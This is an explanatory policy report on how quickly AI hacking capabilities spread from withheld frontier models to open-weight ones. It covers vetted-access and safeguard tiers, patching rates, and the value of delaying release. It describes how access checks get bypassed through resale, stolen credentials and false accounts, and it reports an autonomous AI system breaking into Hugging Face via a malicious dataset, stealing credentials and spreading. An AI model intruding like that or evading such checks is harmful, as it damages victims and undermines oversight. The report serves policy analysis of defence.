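| Mythos Preview | GPT-5.5 | General sale, 23 April | 16 | Puzzles and simulated network |
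| Mythos Preview | GPT-5.6 Sol | General sale, 9 July | 93 | ExploitBench, nearly |
| Mythos Preview | GLM-5.3 | Subscription, 14 August | 129 | Anthropic's browser exploits |
| Mythos Preview | GLM-5.3 | Weights, 28 August | 143 | Anthropic's browser exploits |
| Mythos 5 | GPT-5.5-Cyber | Vetted users, by 23 June | 14 or less | Some benchmarks |
| Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | General sale, 9 July | 30 | ExploitBench, nearly; ahead on ExploitGym |
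| Mythos 5 | GLM-5.3 | Weights, 28 August | 80 | CyberGym only |
| Mythos 5 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Weights, planned by 4 November | 148 | AISI's three defended networks |

If Moonshot kept to its schedule for K3.1 Pro, two Chinese companies each took almost five months to publish something comparable to a withheld Anthropic model. That is within AISI's July estimate of four to seven months. The agreement is partly luck, since one lag is for browser exploits and the other is for attacks on networks.

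Whether one model has matched another depends heavily on the test. GLM-5.3 took 80 days to match Mythos 5 at finding known flaws, but it hadn't matched Mythos 5 at exploiting them. Easy tests don't measure the withheld model's most advanced abilities, which may be the ones that worried its developer.

Even on the same test, a model's score can depend on who runs it. CAISI scored Mythos Preview at 57.2% on ExploitBench, while OpenAI's table lists it at 74.2%. GLM-5.3's 54.4% is about 3 points below the first score and about 20 below the second. Testers may allow different numbers of steps or attempts, or combine the attempts differently. Z.ai, for example, ran each task three times and gave the model credit for every stage it reached in any run.

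There is some reason to trust Z.ai's figure, because its scores for two other open models, 24.4% for GLM-5.2 and 32.2% for Kimi K3, almost match those that UK AISI and CAISI reported together. But that agreement doesn't settle which Mythos Preview score is the right comparison. Anthropic's count, which puts the two models close together, is more useful here because the same team tested both. The setup also matters a lot, since Mythos Preview fully exploited half the flaws in the test that The Decoder described but succeeded in only 14% of Anthropic's attempts.

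### What each developer's restraint was worth

Anthropic could keep a capability from the public only until someone else offered it. For hacking puzzles and attacks on poorly defended networks, that took 16 days, so withholding Mythos Preview achieved little. For browser exploits it took about three months, and the first general product with that capability, GPT-5.6 Sol, had filters. The delay was longer for exploits because of Anthropic's technical lead. If GPT-5.5 had been as good at exploits as it was at puzzles, withholding Mythos Preview would have kept that capability from the public for only a little over two weeks.

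A capability becomes available without restrictions as soon as any developer releases it that way. If developer i reaches the capability on day m_i, counting from 7 April, and then holds back unrestricted access for d_i days, everyone else gets it on the earliest day m_i + d_i across all developers. For exploits at roughly Mythos Preview's level, the dates were as follows.

| Developer | Reached the capability (m) | Further delay (d) | Unrestricted access (m + d) |
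|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Day 0 | No planned end | None |
| OpenAI | Day 93 | No planned end | None |
| Z.ai | Day 129 | 14 days | Day 143 |
| Moonshot | Day 200 | 11 days | Day 211 |

This uses release dates, though each company had its model before release. It also assumes K3.1 Pro is at least as good at browser exploits as Mythos Preview, which AISI's tests on networks don't establish.

If OpenAI had sold GPT-5.6 Sol without filters, unrestricted access would have begun on day 93 instead of day 143, about 50 days earlier. That difference is an upper estimate, because some attackers probably got past OpenAI's or Anthropic's filters. Anthropic's continued filtering of Fable 5 after June would also have mattered much less if an unfiltered Sol had been on sale. Two competitors that both restrict their models can therefore delay unrestricted access much longer than one can alone, even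 without a formal agreement.

When several developers restrict their models, legitimate defenders can also be left without a capable model they can use. When Hugging Face was investigating a breach that involved OpenAI's models, it couldn't use leading American models for the work because of their guardrails, so it used GLM-5.2, an open model. If no capable open model had existed, it would have had to get into a vetted programme during the emergency.

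Z.ai's 14-day delay slowed the spread of these capabilities by the full 14 days, because no other developer was about to publish a similar model. Z.ai could have added up to 68 more days by keeping GLM-5.3 on its own servers until day 211, when Moonshot's weights were due. Any further delay would have required Moonshot to wait as well. An open-weight developer's restraint may therefore be more valuable than Anthropic's when that developer is the only one about to publish, but it has to withhold the weights for months, or never release them, to get most of the benefit.

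That delay would have hurt Z.ai and its customers. By the time of the announcement, its GLM models had found more than 2,400 security flaws, including over 1,000 critical or high-severity ones, and the company presented open weights as a defence everybody could share. Many defenders can't join an American programme or don't want to send their code to a foreign company.

The legal and policy site Lawfare argues that trying to keep dangerous models from bad actors is "an unwinnable battle", and that governments should prepare for a Mythos 5-level model on every desk. The sequence of events supports this as a long-run forecast. K3.1 Pro matched Mythos 5 on AISI's networks within months, though it has about three trillion parameters and is still far too big for a desktop computer. But a delay of almost five months is a real effect, and there is no record of a downloadable model matching Mythos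 5 at writing exploits before K3.1 Pro at the earliest.

Holding back the strongest models might work for longer in biology. Z.ai made GLM-5.3 without training a new base model, and it scored more than twice as high as GLM-5.2 on ExploitBench. On GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, it scored 91.7%, barely above the 91.4% that CAISI had measured for GLM-5.2. Both models were already near the top of that test, so it may have missed some improvement. But GLM-5.3 was also well below the leading models on a broader test of factual knowledge, answering 34% of questions correctly. A few months of practice on computer tasks can evidently make a model much better at hacking, because the computer shows at once whether an exploit works. Checking advice about growing a pathogen requires a laboratory.

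## What can a head start achieve?

A head start can protect people if defenders get a model early and deliver fixes quickly, but it can't stop the capability from spreading. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, shipped 423 security fixes in April 2026, up from 20 to 30 a month in 2025. Many others were much slower. About five months after Anthropic launched Project Glasswing to give defenders early access to Mythos Preview, its public ledger listed 202 fixed flaws out of more than 26,000 findings.

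### The argument for buying time

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi and colleagues, 2024) gives three reasons why society can't rely on controlling AI capabilities at the source. Smaller and smaller groups become able to train advanced systems, so the controls get harder to enforce. The controls sometimes fail even when a developer can enforce them, and they block good uses along with bad ones. The paper therefore argues that society also has to adapt, so that a capability does less harm once many people have it.

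Adaptation can reduce harm at several stages. If a hacker wants to steal passwords with a downloaded model, criminal penalties may deter them, which the paper would call avoidance. An updated browser may block the attack, which is defence. If the attack succeeds, a bank can refund the victims, which is remedy. The paper predicts that some adaptation will happen by itself, but argues that enough of it will take foresight and considerable investment.

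In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the policy researcher Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, proposes making the most of "adaptation buffers". The Cognitive Revolution's podcast page *Helen Toner* defines a buffer as the time between the first demonstration of a capability and its wide availability, which is roughly the diffusion lag. People who work on AI safety commonly argue that the technology must not spread, because advanced AI could make it much easier to attack critical infrastructure or release a new bioweapon, and enough people would want to do so. Toner considers her strategy more realistic than nonproliferation and less authoritarian.

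Western security agencies seem to have reached a similar view by June 2026. That month the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned that AI would transform both attack and defence within months. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, takes the warning to mean that the agencies no longer think anyone can keep powerful hacking capabilities from malicious users.

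*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, gives restriction a smaller role still and puts resilience first. They argue that confining advanced AI to a few companies makes society more fragile, because a failure at one of them can affect everybody. They would rely mostly on defences against misuse that sit outside the model, such as email filters and software updates, which work whichever model an attacker uses.

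Another objection is the effort needed to limit the spread of AI. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* accepts that people will misuse AI, but points out that limiting the spread of nuclear weapons took an international inspectorate, a treaty, decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation. Those limits were at least partly enforceable because a bomb needs enriched uranium, whereas a model's weights are a file that can be copied at almost no cost.

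This objection is much stronger against a permanent ban than against a delay of a few months. Anthropic needed no treaty or inspectors to withhold Mythos Preview. But even a short delay leaves most defenders without the model, so it is worthwhile only if the defenders who do have access get enough done in time.

### Counting the days

Suppose attackers can get an unrestricted model L days after an equally good one is first released with restrictions. A defender gets access d days after the restricted release, and a fix takes p days from the discovery of a flaw to reach users. The fix arrives in time only if the defender finds the flaw by day L − p. So the defender can close in time only the flaws found in the first L − d − p days of access.

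For Mythos Preview, L was 143 days, counting from Anthropic's announcement to the release of GLM-5.3's weights. If, for illustration, d is 30 days and p is 90, then 143 − 30 − 90 leaves 23 days. The defender would have the model for 113 days before attackers caught up, but could fix in time only the flaws found in the first 23 of those days. Flaws found later would still be worth fixing, but attackers could find and use them before they were fixed.

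The result changes a lot from one defender to another.

| Defender | Wait for access (d) | Time for a fix to reach users (p) | Useful days of access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illustrative case | 30 | 90 | 23 |
| Launch partner with fast updates | 0 | 30 | 113 |
| Launch partner with slow repairs and slow users | 0 | 135 | 8 |
| Team admitted when Anthropic enlarged its vetted programme on 6 October | 182 | Any | None |

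The waits in the last three rows come from Anthropic's dates. Launch partners who had the model before the announcement did slightly better than the table suggests. The team in the last row could have used other companies' models in the meantime.

The fixing times are rougher estimates. Thirty days is a guess for a company that updates as fast as Mozilla. The 135 days allow 90 for repairing a flaw and 45 for users to install the patch. Both figures come from a convention that Anthropic follows, under which researchers publish a flaw 90 days after discovering it or, if sooner, about 45 days after a patch becomes available, so that users have time to install it. These are deadlines for publication, and users may update faster or much more slowly.

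The formula also clarifies the dispute with the critics. When developers restrict their models for longer, attackers wait longer, which raises L, but so do defenders outside the programme, which raises d. If both rise by the same number of days, those defenders gain nothing, and all the benefit goes to the partners and their software's users. A developer with only 50 places should therefore offer them to organisations whose software runs on a great many machines and updates automatically.

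Giving everyone the model on the first day would be fairer, but it would set both L and d to zero and leave every flaw open for the full p days. An attacker needs less time to use a flaw than a software maker needs to repair it on every machine, so I expect attackers would gain first.

 A few months' lead for the people who maintain the software avoids at least some of that.

Extra days help a defender most when there are few useful days to begin with. If Z.ai had held back GLM-5.3's weights until day 211, when Moonshot's were due, the illustrative defender would have had 91 useful days instead of 23. Lengthening the lag by about half would have roughly quadrupled the useful days. Shortening p from 90 days to 22 would also have given the defender 91 useful days, without anyone's cooperation.

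In practice, some fixes take longer than others because flaws queue up until people can check and repair them. If maintainers can fix c flaws a day and users take u days to update, about c × (L − d − u) flaws get closed in time. Once there is a backlog, finding them faster makes the queue longer but doesn't get more flaws closed in time.

### How many flaws got fixed

Glasswing's queue is very long. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, written for the security company VulnCheck, Garrity (2026) reviewed Anthropic's public ledger nearly five months after the launch.

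| Status | Findings | Share of all findings |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 202 | 0.8% |
| Reported to the maintainer, no confirmed fix | 2,096 | 8.0% |
| Withdrawn or duplicate | 247 | 0.9% |
| In the ledger but apparently not yet reported | 191 | 0.7% |
| Not yet in the ledger | 23,417 | 89.5% |

Earlier figures from Anthropic, which the Cloud Security Alliance published in June, show that maintainers had fixed 97 of 1,596 reported flaws. They fixed another 105 over roughly the next three months, or just over one a day. At that rate, fixing the 2,096 flaws still waiting would take about five years. If c were one a day, access were immediate and users took 45 days to update, maintainers would have closed about 98 flaws before GLM-5.3's weights came out.

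These counts are unreliable. Anthropic's dashboard listed 421 patched flaws when its ledger listed 202, and Garrity couldn't reconcile the two. If the higher figure is right, clearing the backlog would take about a year and a half. Anthropic had also updated the ledger only twice, both times in bulk, so it's a poor record of when each flaw was fixed. In June, Schneier complained in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* that almost nothing had been patched and that Anthropic was withholding the details people would need to check its claims.

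The main bottleneck is independent review by people, which Anthropic says limits how many flaws it can report. Reviewers have to weed out false alarms and overrated flaws. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used download tool curl, received five findings from Mythos Preview, of which one was a real vulnerability, one was an ordinary bug and three were false alarms. Among the flaws in the ledger that both Claude and the maintainers rated, Claude rated 91.5% as critical or high in severity, while the maintainers gave those ratings to only 51.3%. Far fewer than 26,153 of the findings are therefore dangerous flaws, and the 0.8% figure makes the project look worse than it was.

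The ledger also seems to miss much of what partners fixed in their own products, since it lists fewer fixes in total than a single Firefox release had. According to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*, Mythos Preview helped Mozilla find and fix 271 bugs in Firefox 150, and Mozilla rated 180 of them high in severity.

Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) explains that some of those bugs let an attacker escape from the sandbox, the walled-off part of the browser that displays websites, but only after taking over the sandboxed part with a different flaw. Fixing either flaw stops such an attack, so these repairs were still useful. Automated testing had missed one of the bugs for years.

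Mozilla has paid security engineers and can send an update to every user. A volunteer who maintains a small library in their spare time has neither advantage, and other companies' products may contain old copies of that library for years. Still, other projects have sped up too. Richard Horne, head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), said the Linux kernel project alone had patched more than a thousand vulnerabilities in October (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). Horne credited AI with helping people find and fix flaws faster than ever, though nobody knows how much of this came from early access to restricted models.

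### When a fix helps the attacker

A published fix protects the people who install it, but it also shows attackers where the flaw was. In *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits*, Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026) point out that much real-world harm comes from flaws that are already public but remain unpatched on some devices. The time between a fix becoming public and reaching users is called the patch gap.

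In their Firefox experiment, Epoch AI's researchers had GLM-5.3 exploit this gap. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) reports that the model succeeded against all six versions released between 17 September and 26 October, at about $1,000 each. A victim only had to visit a web page for the attacker to read files on their computer. The model had up to 48 hours for each version, and its fastest success took 12 hours.

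The first attack cost much more than the price per version suggests. The team spent over $100,000 on its Firefox research, including early tests and a realistic offline environment. That would deter a casual criminal but not a well-funded group, which could spread the cost over many attacks. After that first attack, keeping up with a browser that updates weekly would cost about $52,000 a year.

Similar attempts on Google's Chrome cost the team around $100,000 and failed. Good defences evidently still matter, although Ament and colleagues don't consider the failure strong evidence that Chrome is safe from attacks using better prompts or stronger open models.

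Firefox and Chrome now update weekly, which is faster than most software but may still be too slow. If fixes enter the public code at random times and go out with the next weekly update, they wait 3.5 days on average. An attacker who needs two days to build an exploit would have a working one for an average of 1.8 days before the update ships, and an attacker who needs 12 hours would have one for an average of three days. Users who are slow to restart their browsers stay exposed for longer.

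Ament and colleagues recommend that software makers keep security fixes private until they can deliver them, and move them from test versions to the main release sooner. Keeping source code secret protects less than it used to, since Anthropic has shown that Mythos can take a finished Windows update and work out what a fix changed.

The end of a head start looks more dangerous in the experiment than in the simple calculation. In the illustrative case, fixes for flaws the defender finds after day 53 reach users only after attackers have the open model. Some of those fixes will already be public by then, and attackers can use them to find the flaws. A burst of fixes just before a rival releases its weights could therefore leave users worse off for a while than a steadier flow would, unless the fixes stay private or reach users quickly.

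Firefox still had serious flaws after Mozilla's work in the spring. The attacks on the most recent versions also relied on an unpublished vulnerability, which Mozilla patched on 27 October after the researchers reported it. Either Mythos Preview had missed it or programmers had introduced it since. Programmers keep adding code, so defenders have to keep searching after the head start ends, with whatever models they can get.

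### Has the spread caused serious harm?

By late 2026 there was good evidence of more attacks, but not of the catastrophe that some people had predicted. In April, the podcaster Rob Wiblin said that Mythos Preview in the hands of criminals or hostile states would be "an actual disaster". At the end of August, the release of GLM-5.3 gave anyone access to capabilities close to those of Mythos Preview.

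*Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) revisits an earlier post, *The cyber risk discourse is broken*. The earlier post treated this as a test of the prediction and found "little public evidence that much has changed". It argued that even if the weights of Mythos Preview had leaked in April, attacks would have become more frequent but not a different kind of threat.

In late October, software makers disclosed so many critical vulnerabilities, including some in the programming platform GitLab, that people began to call the month "Black October". A few weeks after the post, Lambert still largely defended it but admitted to being nervous about it, and thought "fine" might be the wrong word for a forced and expensive change in how the industry handles software. Lambert also pointed out that finding an exploit is only one step in an attack. An attacker using the Firefox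 exploit, for instance, would still have to get victims to visit the page.

Official assessments changed quickly in November. On the 3rd, Horne warned of an "unprecedented rise" in incidents in the coming months, but experts had not yet seen exploitation increase in line with the number of flaws being found. Three weeks later, the NCSC reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, according to *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026). Attackers were using agent software built for security testing, with cheap open models or access bought from illegal resellers. One such tool, Artex, was reportedly used in a breach at the European Commission.

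The two statements are compatible because the attacks described in the second mostly didn't depend on newly discovered flaws. The NCSC said that none of the weaknesses were "new or novel" and that good security practice would prevent nearly everything it had seen. The agents were faster, cheaper and more thorough than human attackers, and could find a forgotten password or an unprotected connection within minutes. They were also noisy, which made them easy to detect, but the agency warned that later versions might be stealthier.

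The security researcher Joshua Saxe, in *Exploits don't cause cyberattacks*, had given a reason to expect this pattern. Most attackers can already get in with stolen passwords or known flaws that victims haven't patched, so a model that finds new flaws helps them little. Such a model matters more to spies and well-organised criminals, whose attacks may go undetected for months.

The rise began within weeks of GLM-5.3's release, but the timing doesn't prove that the model caused it. The NCSC didn't single out any model, and the illegal resellers show that attackers were using hosted models as well. The new agent software could also account for much of the increase. Still, the timing weakens the claim that open models have had no effect, since the NCSC names them as one reason attacks have become so cheap.

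The value of access controls depends more on the kind of attack than on the number of attacks. Glasswing was aimed at unknown flaws, but most of the victims the NCSC described had left known weaknesses open. Giving Mythos Preview to Microsoft or the Linux Foundation would have done little for them. They needed someone to change old passwords, install existing patches and take unused systems off the internet, which does not require a frontier model. Narayanan and Kapoor's case for resilience is strongest for attacks like these. Saxe, in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, likewise wants the debate to move beyond denying attackers access to frontier models, partly because people with downloaded weights can search for flaws or run long scams out of sight.

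But the autumn's attacks may be a poor guide to the next wave. On 1 December the NCSC told organisations to reassess their risk after two AI models solved the hardest simulated network that the UK's AI Security Institute had built. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) reports that nobody had planted a flaw in that network. The NCSC called the result "a significant step up in cyber capability" and advised IT teams to expose less to the internet and patch within hours. If open-weight models stay about five months behind, one could match that result by around May 2027. To be ready by then, an organisation that takes 90 days to install a fix would have to find its weak points by early February.

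### Why the same lag is worth less in biology

Even the fastest vaccine in history, for Covid-19, took far longer than a typical software fix. Britain authorised the first fully tested vaccine on 2 December 2020, 326 days after the virus's genome was published on 11 January. Most people waited months more for a dose. With a lag of 143 days and no wait for access, a vaccine developed that fast would still come 183 days too late.

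Even that comparison makes biological defense look easier than it is, because vaccine developers need to know which pathogen they're fighting. A defender with Mythos Preview can search a program, find the actual vulnerability and fix it permanently, but a defender with an equally capable biology model can't tell which of many possible pathogens an attacker will choose, and can't immunize people against all of them.

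The time gained would have to go into defences that work against many threats. Companies that make DNA to order can screen for dangerous sequences, but suppliers in many countries have to take part, since an attacker needs only one supplier that doesn't screen. Respirators and other protective equipment need factories and stockpiles. During the Covid-19 pandemic, hospitals in rich countries ran short of simple masks for months, although the design was decades old.

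Suppose, again only as an illustration, that such defences take three years to build. With a lag of 143 days, work would have to begin 952 days, or more than two and a half years, before the first developer had the dangerous model. Extending the lag by two months would hardly change that. But much of this work doesn't require access to the model, so it can begin before any head start. Governments can order masks and require DNA screening without knowing exactly what a future model will be able to do.

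The lag may be longer in biology, and attackers also have to do laboratory work, which gives defenders some extra days that they don't get against hackers. But the Arms Control Association's *Unleashing AI for Peace* argues that high-performance models running on local hardware have already made it impossible to detect this kind of misuse or enforce safeguards against it, and that methods borrowed from nuclear verification are no longer enough.

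Some computer systems have the same problem as biology. Factory controllers and hospital scanners can run for years without an update because stopping them is expensive or risky, or because the manufacturer no longer exists. For a machine that is patched once a year, p can be as long as 365 days, so a five-month head start can be too short even if its owner gets access on the first day. The owner would do better to disconnect the machine from the internet, which could be done in an afternoon.

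## Can developers tell who is using their models?

Developers know a fair amount about the few customers who apply for extra access and very little about everyone else. Even with vetted customers, they can verify a name and an employer much more reliably than what the customer intends to do with the model. Once people download an open-weight model, its developer usually can't tell who is running it.

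### What a check involves

An organisation that wants OpenAI's less restricted security models first fills in a form. OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding* explains that Persona, an identity-checking company, then verifies the applicant as a business, and OpenAI decides whether the organisation is eligible and suitable. OpenAI may also ask about the applicant's security skills and what work the model would do. Customers must promise to test only systems they own or have permission to test.

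Verifying a user's identity does little good if somebody else can get into the account. In the top tier, OpenAI requires single sign-on, which means employees log in through their employer's system. For its most capable security model, it also accepts automated requests only from approved network addresses, unless it agrees otherwise. Individuals need a physical security key, a small device used at login, so a thief with only the password can't get in.

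Developers keep checking customers after admitting them. TechInformed reports that OpenAI's April 2026 action plan requires the company to be able to respond to detected abuse by blocking more requests, cutting quotas, making users log in again, moving them to a lower tier or removing them. To detect abuse, the company has to see what customers do. OpenAI warned in *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) that it might limit access to permissive models for customers whose requests it doesn't retain, and for those who reach its models through another company's platform.

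A provider can monitor a free account, but has no evidence of who the user is, where they work or why they are asking. If a reviewer spent ten minutes checking each of ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users, the work would take about 100,000 person-years. Automatic checks would need far less labour, but over a billion people would still have to prove their identity to use a chatbot.

Developers also learn little about a customer's purpose from the customer's identity. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) points out that even a request to find vulnerabilities in "my code" can come from an attacker. A provider could ask customers to prove that they control a website before helping them test it, much as companies that issue web security certificates already ask for proof of control. That wouldn't work for a browser or an operating system, because anyone may legitimately study a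 copy, and a flaw in it can affect millions of other people.

### From a pilot to Daybreak

OpenAI started Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026 and has since renamed it Daybreak Access. The program originally checked individuals' identities automatically and admitted teams that needed more permissive models by invitation only.

| Date in 2026 | Model | First users |
|---|---|---|
| 5 February | GPT-5.3-Codex | Verified individuals and invited teams |
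| 14 April | GPT-5.4-Cyber | Vetted security companies, organisations and researchers |
| 7 May | GPT-5.5-Cyber, preview | Defenders of critical infrastructure |
| June | GPT-5.5-Cyber, updated | About 30 partners |
| 10 August | GPT-5.6-Cyber | Customers approved for the new top tier, Daybreak Red |
| 5 November | GPT-6 Cyber | Daybreak Red organisations with a further approval |

GPT-5.4-Cyber was a version of GPT-5.4 that OpenAI trained to refuse fewer security requests. It could also analyze compiled programs for flaws or malicious code without the source code. The first GPT-5.5-Cyber was mainly more permissive than GPT-5.5 rather than more skilled, so OpenAI was mostly controlling what customers could get the model to do.

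OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) gives two examples of how responses vary with the user's access and the model. GPT-5.5 declined to build a working demonstration of a published flaw for an ordinary user, but built one for a user with trusted access. It declined to try the same attack on a live website even with trusted access, while GPT-5.5-Cyber went ahead. Penetration testers, whom companies pay to break into their systems, may need a model that will do this, but the model could not verify from the request whether the site's owner had agreed.

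Filters outside the model can block a request, and the model may also refuse it because of its training. In August OpenAI split its programme into Daybreak Blue, which removes many of the filters for ordinary defensive work, and Daybreak Red, which also offers models trained to refuse less. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports the results of an internal test using advanced requests, such as bypassing a login or combining several flaws into one attack.

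| Model and access | Requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, ordinary access | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

Blue made almost no difference here because the model's training still led it to decline, so a person who passes the Blue check gets little extra help with attacks. Blue may still be useful for the work OpenAI intends it for, such as reviewing code and analysing malware, which this test doesn't cover.

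OpenAI has also changed what it blocks. In May, it said its safeguards would still stop trusted users from stealing credentials, hiding in a system, deploying malware or attacking other people's systems. In August, it showed GPT-5.6-Cyber accepting a request to write a tool that gets around a Mac's password protection and decrypts browser cookies, which can give someone access to another person's accounts. Authorised testers sometimes need such tools, but thieves could use them too. OpenAI therefore relies heavily on giving top-tier access to the right people.

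By late November, OpenAI was applying its safeguards as follows.

| Model | Ordinary access | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6.2 Sol and GPT-6.2 Astra | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer refusals |
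| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer refusals, with separate approval |

When OpenAI launched Red in August, it said approved individuals could have it. Now individuals can apply only for Blue, although a few may have Red as an exception. Blue does not yet cover GPT-6.2 Astra, so a verified freelance researcher with Blue faces the same safeguards on that model as anyone else. OpenAI says it is working on extending Blue to Astra. The newest models Blue covers are GPT-6 Sol and Luna, which went on sale in September.

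It is hard to tell how many people OpenAI has admitted. In April, it set a goal of thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. Two days later, its *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) named 17 participating companies, eight of them banks or investment firms. In June, CyberMaterial reported that about 30 partners had the updated GPT-5.5-Cyber. In August, CyberScoop's *OpenAI says Daybreak will expand to offer specialized cyber services* reported partnerships with 16 large security vendors. Shao's *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Cyber also began with a small number of approved customers. The customers with access to the strongest models are clearly a very different group from the members of the broad programme.

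### Anthropic's approach and the life sciences

Anthropic began by choosing a much shorter list of organisations that could use Mythos Preview, while OpenAI invited anyone who could pass its checks to apply. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* quoted Fouad Matin, a cyber researcher at OpenAI, as saying that "no one should be in the business of picking winners and losers" in cybersecurity. In practice OpenAI also chose who got its most permissive models. Anthropic has since opened its Cyber Verification Program to paying professionals, so the two companies now differ less than they did in April. One remaining difference is that all three of Anthropic's tiers include Mythos 5.1 and later models, while OpenAI's lower tier leaves the safeguards on its newest models unchanged. Anthropic's lower tiers presumably keep more safeguards than its top one.

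Both companies have made similar arrangements for life scientists. OpenAI announced a special access programme alongside GPT-5 in August 2025 that gave vetted customers in areas such as biodefence a less restricted model but kept its ban on help with weapons. Anthropic reserves some of Mythos 5.1's life-science abilities for vetted partners.

Verifying a life scientist may be easier than verifying a security researcher. Biologists who work with dangerous organisms usually belong to an institution with a laboratory and a safety committee, whereas a good security researcher may work alone and publish under a pseudonym. But a job at a legitimate laboratory doesn't rule out bad intentions. The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, a senior biodefence researcher at a US Army laboratory, sent the anthrax letters that killed five people in 2001. He would probably have passed any check based on credentials.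 Monitoring might not have helped much either, since an expert may need to ask only a few questions, and each would look like part of the job.

### When the checks fail

Resale is a basic problem because the provider may know who holds an account but not who is using it. China's grey market for Claude suggests that resale is common there, and some of the attackers described in the British cyber agency's November warning had bought resold access. OpenAI forbids Daybreak customers to resell access or build it into products for others, and can remove any customer it catches doing so.

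Anthropic reported in February that about 24,000 false accounts were behind a set of distillation campaigns, averaging roughly 670 exchanges each. In the campaign it described in September, the false accounts averaged about 43,000 each. The September average is far more than a person would type, though a business running automated software could produce as much. Investigators can spot heavy use like this, but someone asking ten questions about a pathogen might leave no unusual pattern.

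Criminals can use stolen credentials to gain an approved customer's access. OpenAI has responded by tightening its rules for individuals. From June it required stronger account protection for those using its most permissive models. In August it announced that every individual in Daybreak would need a hardware key from 1 September, and it later gave existing members until 1 October. Hardware keys protect against stolen passwords but don't stop members from abusing their own access.

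Developers can also make mistakes when verifying users. In August OpenAI said it had corrected a fault in its verification process and revoked the affected users' access to Daybreak Blue. It apologised and invited them to reapply, but didn't promise to readmit them. The fault had probably let people through without a proper check, though some who lost access may have been legitimate users.

### What honest users pay

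Any screening system will make some errors. Suppose 5,000 people apply, 50 of them criminals, and the check stops 90% of the criminals but also wrongly rejects 5% of the honest applicants. The check would keep out 45 criminals and about 250 honest applicants. Whether it is worthwhile depends on how much harm those 45 criminals would have done with the model and what they can use instead.

Rejected applicants may have little recourse. In August, OpenAI did not let them try again or appeal. By November it sometimes let people try again, but its support staff still couldn't override a decision or explain the checks behind it. A member who loses every login method and recovery key may lose the account permanently.

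Applicants also lose some privacy, because they have to give identity information to a company that sees their work. For a security team, that work can include unfixed flaws and customers' passwords. Daybreak approval doesn't include an agreement that OpenAI will delete requests immediately, so a customer who needs one must arrange it separately. OpenAI has good reason to be reluctant to agree to this, because it can't investigate misuse without a record of it.

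Vetting also takes time, which shortens defenders' head start. A large bank can have its compliance department handle the forms, but a volunteer who maintains a small piece of software might give up, even though thousands of companies depend on the code.

Daybreak isn't available in every region, and individuals must be at least 18 and have a paid plan. Age limits are easy to justify, but they exclude some talented young security researchers. Regional limits may weaken defence more, because attackers can target a hospital in a country where its security staff aren't eligible.

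To reduce the financial barrier, OpenAI promised $1 billion on 3 September for subsidised access, training and technical help, according to its *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders*. Nonprofits, open-source maintainers and operators of critical infrastructure can ask for credits, but OpenAI's *Apply for Daybreak access credits* says that applying guarantees neither money nor access to a model.

Many small organisations also lack staff who could use the model. OpenAI's action plan would reach hospitals, schools and water companies through intermediaries, such as the firms that manage their computers. This could help many organisations quickly, but each intermediary has access to many clients' systems, so a break-in at one can be very damaging. TechInformed cites a report from the security company Guardz in which abuse of remote-management tools, which these firms rely on, made up 26% of detected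 threats. OpenAI would vet the intermediary and trust it to control everyone who gets access through it.

### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026 an autonomous AI system broke into Hugging Face, which hosts many of the world's open-weight models. It got in through a malicious dataset, collected credentials and spread to several groups of machines over a weekend. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that investigators had more than 17,000 recorded events to go through and decided to have AI agents reconstruct what had happened.

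Hugging Face first tried to investigate the attack with frontier models from commercial providers. This meant sending the models large numbers of real attack commands, which the providers' filters blocked because they couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2 on its own machines and finished in hours work that would usually have taken days. The company didn't know at the time which model the attacker had used, but OpenAI's models were later found to be involved. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) notes that Hugging Face didn't name the models that had blocked its work.

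Fortune (2026) reported that David Sacks, the Trump administration's former AI adviser, used the case to argue against limiting American models on tasks that Chinese models will do. But Hugging Face said the case was not an argument against safeguards on hosted models, and advised defenders to have a capable model of their own ready before an attack.

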